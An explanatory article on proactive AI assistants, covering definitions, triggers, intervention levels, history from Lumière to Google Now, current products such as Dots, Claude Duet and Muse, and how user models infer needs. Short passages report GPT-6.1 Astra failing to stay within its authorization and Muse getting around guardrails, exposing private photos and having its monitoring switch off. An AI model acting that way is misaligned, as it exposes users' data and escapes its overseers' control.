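# Proactive AI assistants that act on inferred needs without a user request

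## What makes an assistant proactive?

A proactive AI assistant begins work, or contacts its user, without a request for that particular piece of work. Most chatbots respond only after the user types a question. A proactive assistant may instead go through the user's calendar overnight, conclude that she will need something by morning, and have it ready when she wakes. This is an *inferred need*, one that the system works out although she never mentioned it. The system infers it from a *user model*, its stored or computed picture of her personal details, habits, preferences and current aims.

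Present-day assistants of this kind are built from a language model, an agent program and connected apps.

A language model is a program that learns to continue a piece of writing by training on a very large body of text. Further training enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions. It runs only when it receives input.

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that gives it tools, such as web search or email. The model picks a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

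A connected app is an account, such as a mailbox or calendar, that the user has linked to the assistant. The assistant can read the account's contents and, if the user allows it, change them.

### A call and a flight

A consultant's calendar might show a client call at 3:00 p.m. on Thursday, while a booking confirmation in her email shows a flight leaving at 2:30 that afternoon. She may not have noticed the conflict, and she has not asked her assistant for anything. The assistant, which can read both her calendar and email, could stay silent, point out the conflict, draft a message to move the call, or send that message to the client.

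Initiative is appealing here because users can't ask about a clash they don't know about. OpenAI made a similar argument in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), which announced a feature that did research overnight for ChatGPT users. It said that a chatbot that only answers questions is limited by what people know to ask for and leaves every next step to them. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) makes a similar case for robots, arguing that only unprompted help fully spares the user the mental work of delegating.

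But the assistant may have misread the situation. The consultant's calendar and mailbox would look the same if she had booked the seat for a colleague, or had already agreed with the client by phone to talk on Friday.

### Where initiative begins

Definitions of proactivity mostly focus on the absence of a request. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines it as anticipatory behaviour that aims to meet a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". That is a fair first approximation, but it leaves unclear whether timers count as proactive. A reminder that a user set last week also arrives without a request at that moment and concerns something she will need.

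Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, draw a tighter line by asking who first decides what should be done. On their definition an intervention is proactive if it meets four conditions:

1. The system adds something that the user's instruction does not entail: an opportunity to help, a moment to act, a subgoal, a search for information, or a commitment to some outside action.
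2. It had a real alternative, such as silence or simply finishing the task as specified.
3. It selected the action from beliefs about the user's objective, the surroundings and the consequences.
4. Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a task that user and system share.

The reminder fails the first condition because the consultant set its time and content. Pointing out the clash meets all four. Choosing the wording of a summary she requested does not count, since the request already covers it. Asking a question can count. If she writes "sort out Thursday" and the assistant weighs asking what she means against going ahead on a guess, that is a proactive decision, even though she wrote first. Researchers who study conversation also use the word this broadly. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) counts any initiative an agent takes during an ongoing exchange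 as proactivity.

The fourth condition concerns purpose, while the others concern mechanism. Suppose the assistant's maker sells hotel rooms, and the assistant sends the consultant an offer for her destination purely to earn a commission. By this definition, the offer would not be proactive service, even if it relied on the same booking and user model as a warning about the clash. The condition marks a difference that users have reason to care about, though one can object that a description of behaviour should not depend on motive.

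### Four triggers

A trigger is whatever starts a run of the system. The simplest is a direct request, such as when the consultant asks whether anything clashes with her flight and the assistant compares the booking with the calendar. A proactive assistant would do the same work, but here the consultant decided it was worth doing.

Some assistants act on a schedule that the user sets. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced Tasks, which lets people tell ChatGPT to do something at a given time, such as give an overview of the day's financial news when the market closes (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said that such prompts let ChatGPT "proactively reach out", as quoted in Popular Science's *How to use tasks and reminders inside ChatGPT*. This is the looser, commercial sense of "proactive", because ChatGPT sends the first message but the user has chosen the time and subject.

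With an event rule, the user or a designer specifies an event instead of a time. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains how this works in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents. When something happens in a linked service, such as a new file appearing in a shared folder, the trigger sends the agent information about the event along with instructions. The agent then picks one or more actions from a set that its author defined beforehand. Microsoft describes such agents as acting autonomously but states that they do not invent new actions on the spot. The consultant could write a rule to check the calendar whenever an airline confirmation arrives and report any overlap. It would catch Thursday's clash, but only if she had foreseen this kind of trouble and written the rule.

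The remaining trigger, and the only one that is fully proactive, is the system's own judgment that a need exists. Nobody wrote a rule about flights, but the assistant looks through the information it can access, finds two conflicting entries, and concludes that the consultant would want to know.

Products mix the four. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's tasks now include one-time and recurring jobs, monitoring for changes, and responses to certain events, all on the same page of the app. Some mixing is unavoidable because a language model cannot judge anything while it is not running, so even the most proactive assistant needs a clock or an event to start it.

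OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own devices, is a clear example of a proactive assistant. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a timer starts a run every thirty minutes by default, and the model then checks for anything that needs attention. Users can change the interval or add a checklist. The timer determines when the model runs, and the model decides whether to report anything and what to report. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send the result to anyone until the user picks a destination.

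*A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of open-source AI companions, found further combinations in their code. In Leon, the model uses its memory and the context to look for things to raise with the user, and may find none. If the model classifies the user's reply as a refusal, the program waits longer before it tries again. In Letta Code, a scheduled run may end without a message to the user. How often a clock starts such a system would therefore be a poor measure of how much initiative it takes.

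Two research designs make it harder to separate a schedule from a judgment. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment that replays weeks of real events, includes agents that create, change and delete their own timers. *PersonalAlign* (2026) describes how an assistant can learn from records of a user's past behaviour when and in what situations to offer a suggestion. The assistant then responds to those conditions much as it would to a fixed rule. Both designs count as the system's own judgment because the user set neither the timers nor the conditions.

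This is also why sorting triggers by what happens just before a run is not enough. Oh and colleagues distinguish work that follows from an ongoing request, an outside event, or the agent's own review. An arriving email is an outside event whether the consultant told the assistant what to do with it or the assistant came up with the idea itself, but who had the idea matters more for permission than the email's arrival.

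### How far the assistant goes

Once a run has started, the assistant can intervene a little or a lot. The table ranks six levels of intervention.

| Level | In the flight example |
|---|---|
| Notice | The assistant registers that the call and the flight overlap. Nothing reaches the consultant. |
| Prepare | It looks up free slots and writes a draft, but keeps both to itself. |
| Notify | It sends her a line about the clash. |
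| Propose | It shows her a message to the client and waits for her yes. |
| Act reversibly | It puts a provisional hold on Friday morning in her own calendar, which she can delete. |
| Act irreversibly | It sends the message, and the client reads it. |

The wait at the fourth level is an *approval step*. At the first two levels, the consultant hears nothing from the assistant, so she cannot tell whether it noticed anything.

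Researchers use coarser scales than the six-level one. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has four actions: None, Notification, Suggestion and Intervention. Under None, the system waits for a question. Notification and Suggestion both leave the user to confirm and differ only in how direct they are. Under Intervention, the system makes the choice for the user. Oh and colleagues use prepare, suggest and execute. Tang and colleagues use silent, ask, assist and act, which makes asking a separate category. On the six-level scale, a question such as "Do you still want Thursday's call?" is close to a notification, since it takes a moment of the user's attention and changes nothing else.

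All three scales put every completed action in a single top class. Tang and colleagues treat reversibility as a separate requirement. Reversibility deserves its own level, because the consultant can correct a wrong calendar entry in a few seconds, while a wrong message to a client may damage her standing in a way that no second message can repair. The type of command also doesn't determine whether an action is reversible. For example, rebooking a flight is easy to undo on a flexible ticket and expensive to undo on a cheap one.

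The levels are ranked by how far the assistant acts on its own, not by how much it interrupts the user. A proposal interrupts the consultant, while she may never notice a provisional hold. An assistant designed only to spare her attention might therefore act more and ask less. But *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) reports that users typically prefer to keep control, favouring low levels of proactivity at first and higher levels as they grow familiar with the system.

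Proactivity also differs from autonomy, which is the degree to which a system works without the user's involvement. Tang and colleagues point out that a system can volunteer advice and do nothing further, or carry out an explicit request entirely on its own. If the consultant asks the assistant to move the call and it handles all the correspondence, it is highly autonomous but hardly proactive. If it only sends her an unrequested line about the clash, it is highly proactive but hardly autonomous.

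### From Google Now to language models

Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip, offered help without being asked in the 1990s. Google brought the idea to phones in 2012 with Google Now, a feature of its search app that displayed small panels of information called cards. Google's *Android @ I/O* announced that cards would "appear at the moment you need them most", with the weather before the day began and the traffic before the user left for work. Flights were a prominent early use. Gultekin (2013), in *New Google Now*, mentions updates to flight times and a boarding pass that appears when the user arrives at the airport.

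Google Now inferred some needs from a user's past searches. Search Engine Land's *"Google Now" Moving Well Beyond Search, Becoming Mobile Assistant* reports that scores for two baseball teams appeared on its writer's phone during the 2012 playoffs. He had searched for the scores before but had never set up an alert.

Google Now mostly just notified users, and only about kinds of need that its designers had foreseen. It had separate cards for parcels, parking and the next appointment. At first it could find boarding passes in email only for United Airlines, and other airlines were added later. Google had largely dropped the name by late 2016. The voice assistants of the same decade, Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, mostly waited for a command, so *The New Social Image* (2026) treats them as reactive.

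Language models removed two limits, so designers no longer have to list users' needs in advance. The models can read unstructured personal data. If a client writes "Thursday after lunch still works, same number as last time," a model can recognize that this confirms a call, even though no engineer built a template for that wording. They can also carry out open-ended tasks, so a system that finds that the call clashes with a flight can compare later flights and write the client a tactful note.

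The more kinds of needs an assistant tries to infer, the more kinds of mistakes it can make. When OpenAI launched Pulse, it warned that the feature might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. In 2026 the company began to withdraw Pulse and, as the news site Pulse 2.0 reported, suggested that users schedule daily briefings instead, which let them choose the time and subject themselves. Other firms have moved toward proactive assistants. An investor cited in Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* sees the ability to work proactively as the big difference between older assistants and new ones such as Meta's Muse.

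### Permission and purpose

The consultant let the assistant read her mailbox and calendar by linking them, but that does not give it permission to write to her clients. Tang and colleagues keep permission in a record separate from the system's beliefs about the user, and only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter that record. The assistant's belief that she would agree does not count as consent, however confident it is. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that permission can also expire, so an action authorized last week may not be authorized today.

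*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) distinguishes two things called proactivity: anticipating a person's likely needs and pursuing goals that a system maintains internally. The two can look alike from outside. A message that moves the call might serve the consultant's wish to keep her client, a company's wish to make its product indispensable, or a goal of the system itself. Initiative therefore raises the questions of what permission the system has to act and whose goal it serves, which an assistant that only answers can mostly avoid.

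## What do current assistants do without being asked?

As of December 2026, assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all read users' accounts and raise matters the users haven't asked about. Without being asked, they mostly find and research things, write drafts and send notifications. The companies say their assistants will normally ask for approval before sending an email or spending money. The bigger jobs in the companies' announcements, such as selling a car or building a web app, begin when the user assigns them.

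Some of these products are morning briefings, which run once a day and give the user a page of items to read. The others are always-on agents, which have their own computers in a data centre and so keep working when the user's phone is off. They can carry out tasks as well as report on them.

### Morning briefings

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse on 25 September 2025, at first only for Pro subscribers on phones. Each night ChatGPT went through users' saved memories, past chats and feedback, chose topics that seemed relevant, and researched them. By morning the results were in the app as illustrated summaries called cards. Users got five to ten cards a day, followed by a message that there were no more, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI rolls out Pulse, personalized reports from ChatGPT*. Cards they didn't save or respond to disappeared after a day.

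OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* gives the example of a user who once asked about her urban garden. Because ChatGPT remembers that she loves tomatoes, Pulse might research the best variety for her space. This need is inferred, though modest, and Pulse did only research and drafting. With a calendar connected, it might also outline a meeting agenda or remind her to buy a birthday present.

ChatGPT did not read Gmail or Google Calendar in the background for Pulse by default. The user had to permit this separately for each app by switching on a setting called "Allow proactive activity".

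Users could also request topics for the next day. OpenAI tested Pulse with a group of college students before the launch, and many began to find it useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. OpenAI gave no numbers, but the finding is at odds with the product's appeal, which was that users didn't have to ask.

When OpenAI announced that it would retire Pulse, it gave Pro users 14 more days and directed them to ChatGPT's scheduled tasks. It said that proactive features work best when users can steer them, and that Pulse users had taken strongly to tasks.

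The change still leaves some decisions to ChatGPT. OpenAI suggests that former Pulse users ask for daily suggestions, drawn from their chats and emails, that they "might find useful or interesting". The user requests the briefing, but ChatGPT picks the subjects. Other scheduled tasks leave much less to inference. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* lists some of OpenAI's examples, including refreshing a meeting agenda from new Slack messages and updating a presentation when feedback arrives by email. In both, the user specifies the event and the job.

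Google still offers a briefing close to Pulse's original form. Its Gemini app automatically produces a Daily Brief each morning from Gmail, Google Calendar and the user's chats with Gemini. Users cannot set the time, according to Google's product page, *Daily Brief*. To receive the briefing, they have to connect Google Workspace, the company's suite of email and office apps, and turn on Gemini's memory.

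9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* describes the brief's three parts. "Top of mind" lists tasks with upcoming deadlines, "FYI" lists other dated items, and "Looking ahead" suggests next steps towards long-term goals. The user can mark an item complete, start a chat about it, or look up where it came from. If Gemini had mistaken a colleague's booking for hers, the consultant with the flight clash could open the email and see why.

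In May 2026, Google announced a digest called Daily Brief for paying subscribers in the United States. It still required a subscription in late August, according to Oberoi's *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (2026), but Google has since made it free in the United States. Google had earlier put a similar digest, Daily Hub, on its Pixel 10 phones and then removed it after poor feedback from users, according to Android Authority's *Google turns Gemini into a proactive AI agent* (2026).

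### Always-on agents

An always-on agent runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from other users' machines. The agent has its own web browser and can access any apps the user has linked.

#### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference. Each user names a dot, links some of the more than 4,000 apps it can work with, and messages it through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. When the user has given it nothing to do, the dot carries out what OpenAI calls proactive research, using read-only connections according to Digital Trends (2026). Such a connection would let a dot find the consultant's flight booking in her mailbox, but not write to her client. Read-only access is a firmer limit than an instruction, which the model can misread.

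For everything else, the user sets Custom Rules, which sort actions into those the dot has standing permission to perform alone, those that need the user's approval each time, and those it may never perform. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that an invoice has not gone out, prepares it without being asked, and leaves it for the user to approve and send.

At first only Pro and Business Premium subscribers could use Dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that the cheapest Pro plan cost $100 a month. It also reports that OpenAI had just shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorization. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

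On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots, its AI agents, to the $20 Plus plan and to Europe. The company's list of plans with access, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*, now includes Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise. OpenAI has given no date for free accounts. Subscribers in the United States can also let a dot shop through ChatGPT Wallet, but must approve every purchase.

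Since the December update, a dot is "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but still checks before important actions, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Users repeat themselves less, but the dot has to infer what the earlier permission covered. If the consultant once approved a message moving one client's call, that approval might or might not cover a similar message to another client.

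Users have less control over a dot's memory than over its actions. They can ask it not to use a piece of information, but cannot delete individual memories. They have to delete the whole dot to clear its memory, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

#### Anthropic's Claude Duet

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October 2026, aimed at professionals and small-business owners. Duet sends a short briefing each morning and may also have draft email replies ready for review. It then checks the user's connected accounts every few hours and messages her if something seems to need attention. She can tell it which topics to raise and how often.

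Duet checks at intervals to limit the cost of running the model. Constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. The background checks already count towards that allowance. The delay matters when a need is urgent. If an airline emailed the consultant at ten in the morning to bring her flight forward, Duet might not read the message until early afternoon, which would be soon enough for a flight on Thursday but too late for one at noon that day.

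Anthropic has published the most detailed rules of any company here. It said in a launch statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), that Duet should get the user's approval before sending messages, making payments, signing documents or deleting things. The approval request shows what Duet proposes to do, where, and with what content. The user must approve each payment and each new account separately.

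Even with the user's approval, Duet may not enter another person's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts, and it may not share passwords, full card numbers or government identification numbers. The same rules apply to routines that run in the background, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

An automated check outside the model that does the work judges whether each action fits what the user intended. Anthropic keeps the check separate so that if hidden instructions in a web page or email mislead the model, they do not also mislead the check.

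It is unclear whether Duet needs approval for every message it sends. Anthropic's launch statement covers any message, while Help Net Security, writing five days later, describes approval for "potentially sensitive messages". If the second description is right, Duet might send a note it judged harmless to the client before the consultant had seen it.

Few people can use Duet so far. Anthropic admits Pro and Max subscribers in the United States from a waitlist, in waves, and its *Release notes* (2026) record no wider release up to 12 November. The company warns that Duet may misread an email thread or misjudge what is urgent. Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that Duet treats personal errands as less urgent than work.

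#### Meta's Muse

Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, has the widest intended audience of the always-on agents. It has a free tier and works through its own app or WhatsApp. Mynavi News reported that by 18 September it was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse makes suggestions unprompted and can act on details a person mentioned only once. It might suggest a menu for a dinner party, or take account of friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Muse can also draw on other Meta apps, for example to turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

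Muse goes further when a person tells it about a goal. It makes a plan and then, in Meta's words, "advances the work on its own". If someone says she wants to run a marathon in spring, Muse may suggest a different training plan for a busy week without being asked. Tang and colleagues' definition counts subgoals as proactive if the request did not entail them, so a single message about a goal can lead to a good deal of proactive behavior.

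Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The user also decides whether Muse may only read their email or also send it from their account, and can view a record of what Muse has done and plans to do. A second program on the same machine, the Sentinel, inspects everything Muse tries to send to the internet. Muse cannot override the Sentinel, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Anthropic lists actions that stay off limits even if the user approves them, but Meta's announcement lists none.

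#### Google's Gemini Spark

Google announced Gemini Spark and Daily Brief in May 2026. It described Spark as a round-the-clock agent that can watch for school emails and deadlines or search credit card statements for forgotten subscriptions. Users would have to approve high-stakes actions, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*.

Much of what Google's launch material for Gemini Spark calls "proactive" is ordinary delegation. Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, calls Spark a task delegation feature, which fits most of Google's examples better than "proactive". For example, a parent who asks Spark to track school deadlines has already identified the need. In July Google opened Spark to Pro subscribers in the United States and to subscribers of its top plan, Ultra, in most other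 countries, but not in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland or Nigeria.

#### The products side by side

| Product | What starts a run | What it reads | What it does unasked | Approvals and bars | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | A clock, once a night | Memory, chats and feedback; Gmail and Calendar if the user opts in | Researches topics and shows cards | Shows research only, so there is nothing to approve | Pro subscribers, until the end of OpenAI's 14-day notice |
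| Gemini Daily Brief | A clock, once each morning | Gmail, Calendar, Gemini chats and other connected apps | Lists priorities and suggests next steps | Shows a list only, so there is nothing to approve | People with personal Google accounts in the US, free of charge |
| Dots | A user's message, or the dot's own background research | Connected apps and files | Researches over read-only connections and sends notifications | User's rules allow an action, require a yes or block it; every Wallet purchase needs a yes | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers |
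| Claude Duet | A user's message, a morning clock, or a check every few hours | Connected apps and Claude's memory | Sends a briefing and alerts, drafts replies | Needs a yes to send, pay, sign or delete; may never trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter other people's accounts | US Pro and Max subscribers, by waitlist |
| Muse | A user's message, a scheduled job, or a change in something it is following | Connected apps, including Instagram, and its own memory | Makes suggestions and advances goals that the user has shared | Needs a yes for sensitive actions such as emailing or buying; the Sentinel checks all outgoing traffic | US adults, with a free tier |
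| Gemini Spark | Mostly a task from the user | Gmail, Docs and other connected apps | Keeps watch on emails and deadlines | Needs a yes for high-stakes actions | Pro subscribers in the US, Ultra subscribers in most countries |

The table leaves out features that the companies have promised but not released. OpenAI plans to give each dot an email address and to let dots join meetings, where they could raise problems as people talk. Meta promised a version of Muse for later in 2026 that encrypts a user's data with a key only the user holds. At launch, Meta relied on company policy to keep its employees out of that data, as AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* points out.

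### OpenClaw's wake-up

OpenClaw works on the same principle as the commercial agents but lets users control more settings, including how often a timer runs the model and what checklist, if any, the model works through. At the default interval of thirty minutes, the model runs 48 times a day, compared with perhaps six or eight for Duet, which checks every few hours. OpenClaw would therefore detect the consultant's changed flight within half an hour if it could read her mail, but it would also make many more runs that find nothing.

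The checklist also changes what kind of initiative the system takes. If it includes "look for clashes between flights and calls", OpenClaw is following a rule that the consultant wrote because she foresaw the problem. Without a checklist, the model has to work out for itself what she would want to know. Two people with the same program and the same timer can therefore have assistants that differ greatly in how proactive they are.

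### Reports from early users

Nearly everything above comes from the companies, which know their designs best but also want to sell them. Users have reported less so far, and their accounts are more mixed.

Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics of AI agents. She set up a dot, gave it nothing further to do, and says she was amazed when it began notifying her of things it had noticed. This supports OpenAI's claim that dots volunteer observations with almost no instruction. But she gives no examples and does not say how many notifications were useless, so her account cannot show how often a dot is right.

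AI Central relays a Reuters report on Meta employees who tested Muse up to the week of its launch. One said it had handled itineraries and ground transport throughout a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Others found that it got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos, that it repeatedly logged them out, or that its monitoring switched off without explanation. These few second-hand cases date from before or around the release, so they show only that such failures can happen.

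The monitoring failure matters most for a proactive assistant. A user can tell that a chatbot is broken when her question goes unanswered, but if an assistant stops watching her mailbox, she hears nothing, just as she would if nothing needed her attention. Muse's record of past and planned actions and the activity view that OpenAI added to Dots in December could help her notice the failure, but only if she thinks to check them.

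Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta's AI laboratory, writes that letting Muse run unattended in the company's own trials "didn't always work out as planned" and that Muse will still make mistakes. Anthropic says it is still testing Duet's judgment about when to message people.

### How much of this is inferred?

Current assistants do less without being asked than their marketing implies. Anthropic contrasts Duet with its ordinary Claude app, which waits for the user to open a chat. Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* quotes the company as saying that Duet flags what needs attention each morning, takes tasks by message, and gets in touch when a task is done or needs approval. Only the morning flagging rests on an inferred need, since the user starts the tasks and the later messages are progress reports on them.

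The same is true of other products. When Muse reports after two days that it has a buyer for a car, the owner may be surprised, but did ask it to sell the car. Engadget suggests that a scientist could have Duet flag new papers in her field. Monitoring a subject she chose is much like the event rules in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

An observer can't always tell from an assistant's action whether it is following an event rule or acting on an inferred need. For example, OpenAI says that a dot can investigate a software bug the moment somebody mentions it in Slack. The dot is following an event rule if the team told it to watch the channel for bugs, but it is acting on an inferred need if it was only a member of the channel and decided by itself to investigate.

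The model picks every item in a briefing, so almost all of the content relies on inference, but much of that inference is shallow. A Daily Brief that lists the consultant's Thursday call repeats an entry she made herself. The same briefing can also point out that the call overlaps with her flight, which takes more inference, and conclude that she would rather move the call than the flight, which takes still more.

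Current assistants have the most freedom to act on tasks the user has handed over, and the least on needs they have inferred themselves. Pulse and Daily Brief choose their own subjects but can only display the results. Dots do research without being asked, but only through read-only connections. Duet may come up with a reply on its own, but according to Anthropic's launch statement, it has to show the user the reply before sending it.

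Standing permission could weaken this separation. Suppose the consultant is tired of approving routine scheduling messages and tells her dot that it may send them without asking. She probably means messages about meetings she has told it to arrange. It is less clear whether her permission also covers a message that the dot came up with on its own after it noticed the clash on Thursday.

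## How does an assistant infer a need that nobody stated?

An assistant infers a need from raw data in five steps. It collects observations, such as emails or mouse clicks, and records what they suggest about the person in a user model. It then retrieves the parts of the model relevant to the present, generates candidate needs from them, and assigns a confidence to each. In the flight example, the assistant records a booking and a calendar entry, stores that the consultant flies at 2:30 on Thursday, retrieves that fact when it looks at Thursday's calls, and infers that she probably wants the call moved.

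### Lumière

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 to work out what users of office software were trying to do and what help they needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes a user's goals from her needs. A goal is the task she is working on, such as making a chart. A need is information or an automated action that would reduce the time or effort the task takes. Two people with the same goal can have different needs, since an expert at charts needs no help making one.

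Before building the model, the researchers tested whether people could infer a user's goals by watching the screen. Volunteers worked in Excel while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and occasionally typed advice. The volunteers had been told that the advice would come from an experimental help system that was watching them work. The experts could identify the volunteers' goals, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood what a volunteer was doing only after a period of confusion.

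Wrong advice did harm because volunteers took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts became more cautious and phrased their advice conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x".

The studies also showed which behaviours suggest what a user needs. A user who opens one menu after another may be looking for a command, and one who undoes her last action probably got a result she didn't want. A sudden pause can mean that the user is stuck. Excel produced only clicks and keystrokes, so the team wrote a small language for combining these into larger events such as "menu surfing".

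Lumière interpreted these events using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. A user who would welcome help is more likely to pause, so an arrow runs from needing help to pausing. Another arrow runs from distraction to pausing, because people also stop working when the phone rings. Experts estimated the probabilities, and the program used them to work backwards from observed behaviour to its likely causes. The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem.

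Lumière gave older evidence less weight. For some actions, experts specified how long the evidence kept its full weight and how quickly the weight then declined, sometimes as a half-life measured by the number of actions the user took afterwards. Lumière also kept a lasting profile of the tasks a user had completed and the help topics the user had read, and used it to adjust its estimates of the user's needs.

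### The flight clash in numbers

Bayes' rule is the formula for working backwards from evidence to cause. It turns a *prior*, the probability of a cause before seeing the evidence, into a *posterior*, its probability afterwards.

Suppose the prior that the consultant wants Thursday's call moved is 0.1. If she does want it moved, the chance that her records show a clash with a flight is 0.8. If she doesn't, the chance is 0.05, which allows for cases such as a seat she booked for a colleague. These figures are invented for illustration. The posterior is:

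(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

Of 1,000 such calls, she would want to move 100, and 80 of those would show a clash. She would be happy with the other 900, but 45 of those would show a clash too. She would therefore want to move 80 of the 125 calls with a clash, or 64%.

Now suppose the assistant sees that she looked through Friday's free slots just after reading the airline's email. If she is three times as likely to do this when she wants the call moved as when she doesn't, the clue has a *likelihood ratio* of 3. The odds that she wants it moved were 0.64 to 0.36, or about 1.78 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives 5.33 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84.

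The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that once we know whether she wants the call moved, neither clue makes the other more or less likely. Many clues in a mailbox are not independent. If her calendar had created a "Flight to Boston" entry automatically from the confirmation email, the entry would add no new evidence, and an assistant that counted both would be overconfident.

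The prior matters just as much. If she wants to move only one call in fifty, the same clash gives a posterior of about 0.25, so the assistant would probably be wrong. A user model helps because it can base the prior on the consultant's own record of moving calls instead of a guess about people in general.

### What Microsoft shipped

Microsoft released the Office Assistant in January 1997 with Office 97. It drew on the Lumière prototype but left out much of what tailored Lumière's inferences to a particular person and moment. It covered thousands of possible goals in each application, but with shallower models. It did not keep a lasting profile of the user or estimate her skill. It used only her last few actions, while Lumière could recognise patterns over time. If she typed a question, it analysed the words but ignored her recent actions, while Lumière combined the two.

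Microsoft also left out the part that offered help when the model estimated that the user wanted it. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the user saw the results of the inference only after asking for help. The unrequested offers people remember from the paper clip therefore didn't come from Lumière's estimate of whether the user wanted help.

The paper clip's poor reputation is therefore weak evidence against Lumière's method. But the researchers published no accuracy figures for the prototype, so there is little evidence that the full version would have done better.

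### From screenshots to statements about a person

Lumière's designers had to define every problem and every kind of evidence in advance. Nearly three decades later, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system without that restriction. Language models write its user model in ordinary sentences, based on whatever appears on a person's screen.

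The program takes screenshots as the user clicks and types, and a model that can read images turns them into a written account. A privacy check then compares each new observation with what the system has learned about what the user shares and with whom. The check is meant to let through a work email about a conference and to block a bank password.

A language model next writes propositions, which are short statements about the user, each with a confidence and a reason. From a friend's wedding invitation, it might write that the user is invited to the wedding, with a confidence of 1.0, because the invitation is on the screen. It might add that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of only 0.4, because nobody has said so. It also estimates how quickly each proposition will go out of date. A proposition that the user is a doctoral student stays true for years, but one about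 a programming error she is fixing may be out of date by the afternoon. The model revises its earlier propositions as new observations arrive.

When an application needs to know something about the user, the system retrieves related propositions and can favour recent ones. In one demonstration, the researchers asked an ordinary language model whether it was a good time for the paper's first author to watch a film. The model answered yes and recommended psychological thrillers, which the author dislikes. With access to the user model, it took into account that the author had a paper due within hours and many comments still to resolve.

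The researchers also built an assistant, Gumbo, that turns propositions into candidate needs. For each new proposition, it retrieves related ones, generates five suggestions, and estimates how likely the user is to find each one valuable. In the wedding example, it had a confidence of 0.8 that the user was going to the wedding in Chicago, 0.6 that he owned no suitable clothes, and 0.5 that he had to watch his budget. From these propositions, it could suggest a search for cheap suit rentals.

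Uncertainty accumulates quickly in that suggestion. If it is useful only when all three propositions are true, and they are independent, the chance that it is useful is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. Gumbo instead asks the language model for a new confidence in the suggestion as a whole, which may account for connections between the propositions but may also hide how many guesses the suggestion depends on.

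A language model writes the confidence scores, so only testing can show whether they match how often the system is right. Shaikh and colleagues gave the system recent emails from 18 people and asked those people to judge the propositions it produced. On average, 76% were accurate. The propositions with the highest confidence were all accurate, and the wrong ones tended to have low confidence, which is what researchers mean by a *well calibrated* system.

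The result is encouraging, but it concerns statements about people rather than their needs. In the wedding example, the proposition with full confidence only repeats the invitation. A proactive assistant would act on the proposition about a suit, which has a confidence below one half. The perfect score at the top of the scale may partly reflect how many propositions were easy.

A trial of Gumbo came closer to measuring needs. Five people let it watch their screens for five days. They found a meaningful number of its suggestions useful and well executed, and two asked to keep it afterwards. For one participant, it drew up a detailed plan for a move across the country. The researchers reported problems with privacy and with propositions that were too candid. Five people are too few to estimate how often such suggestions are right.

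### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

Commercial assistants build much of their user model from past chats. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved facts mostly after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, the company added a background process that reviews earlier chats and automatically selects what to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version of this process in 2026.

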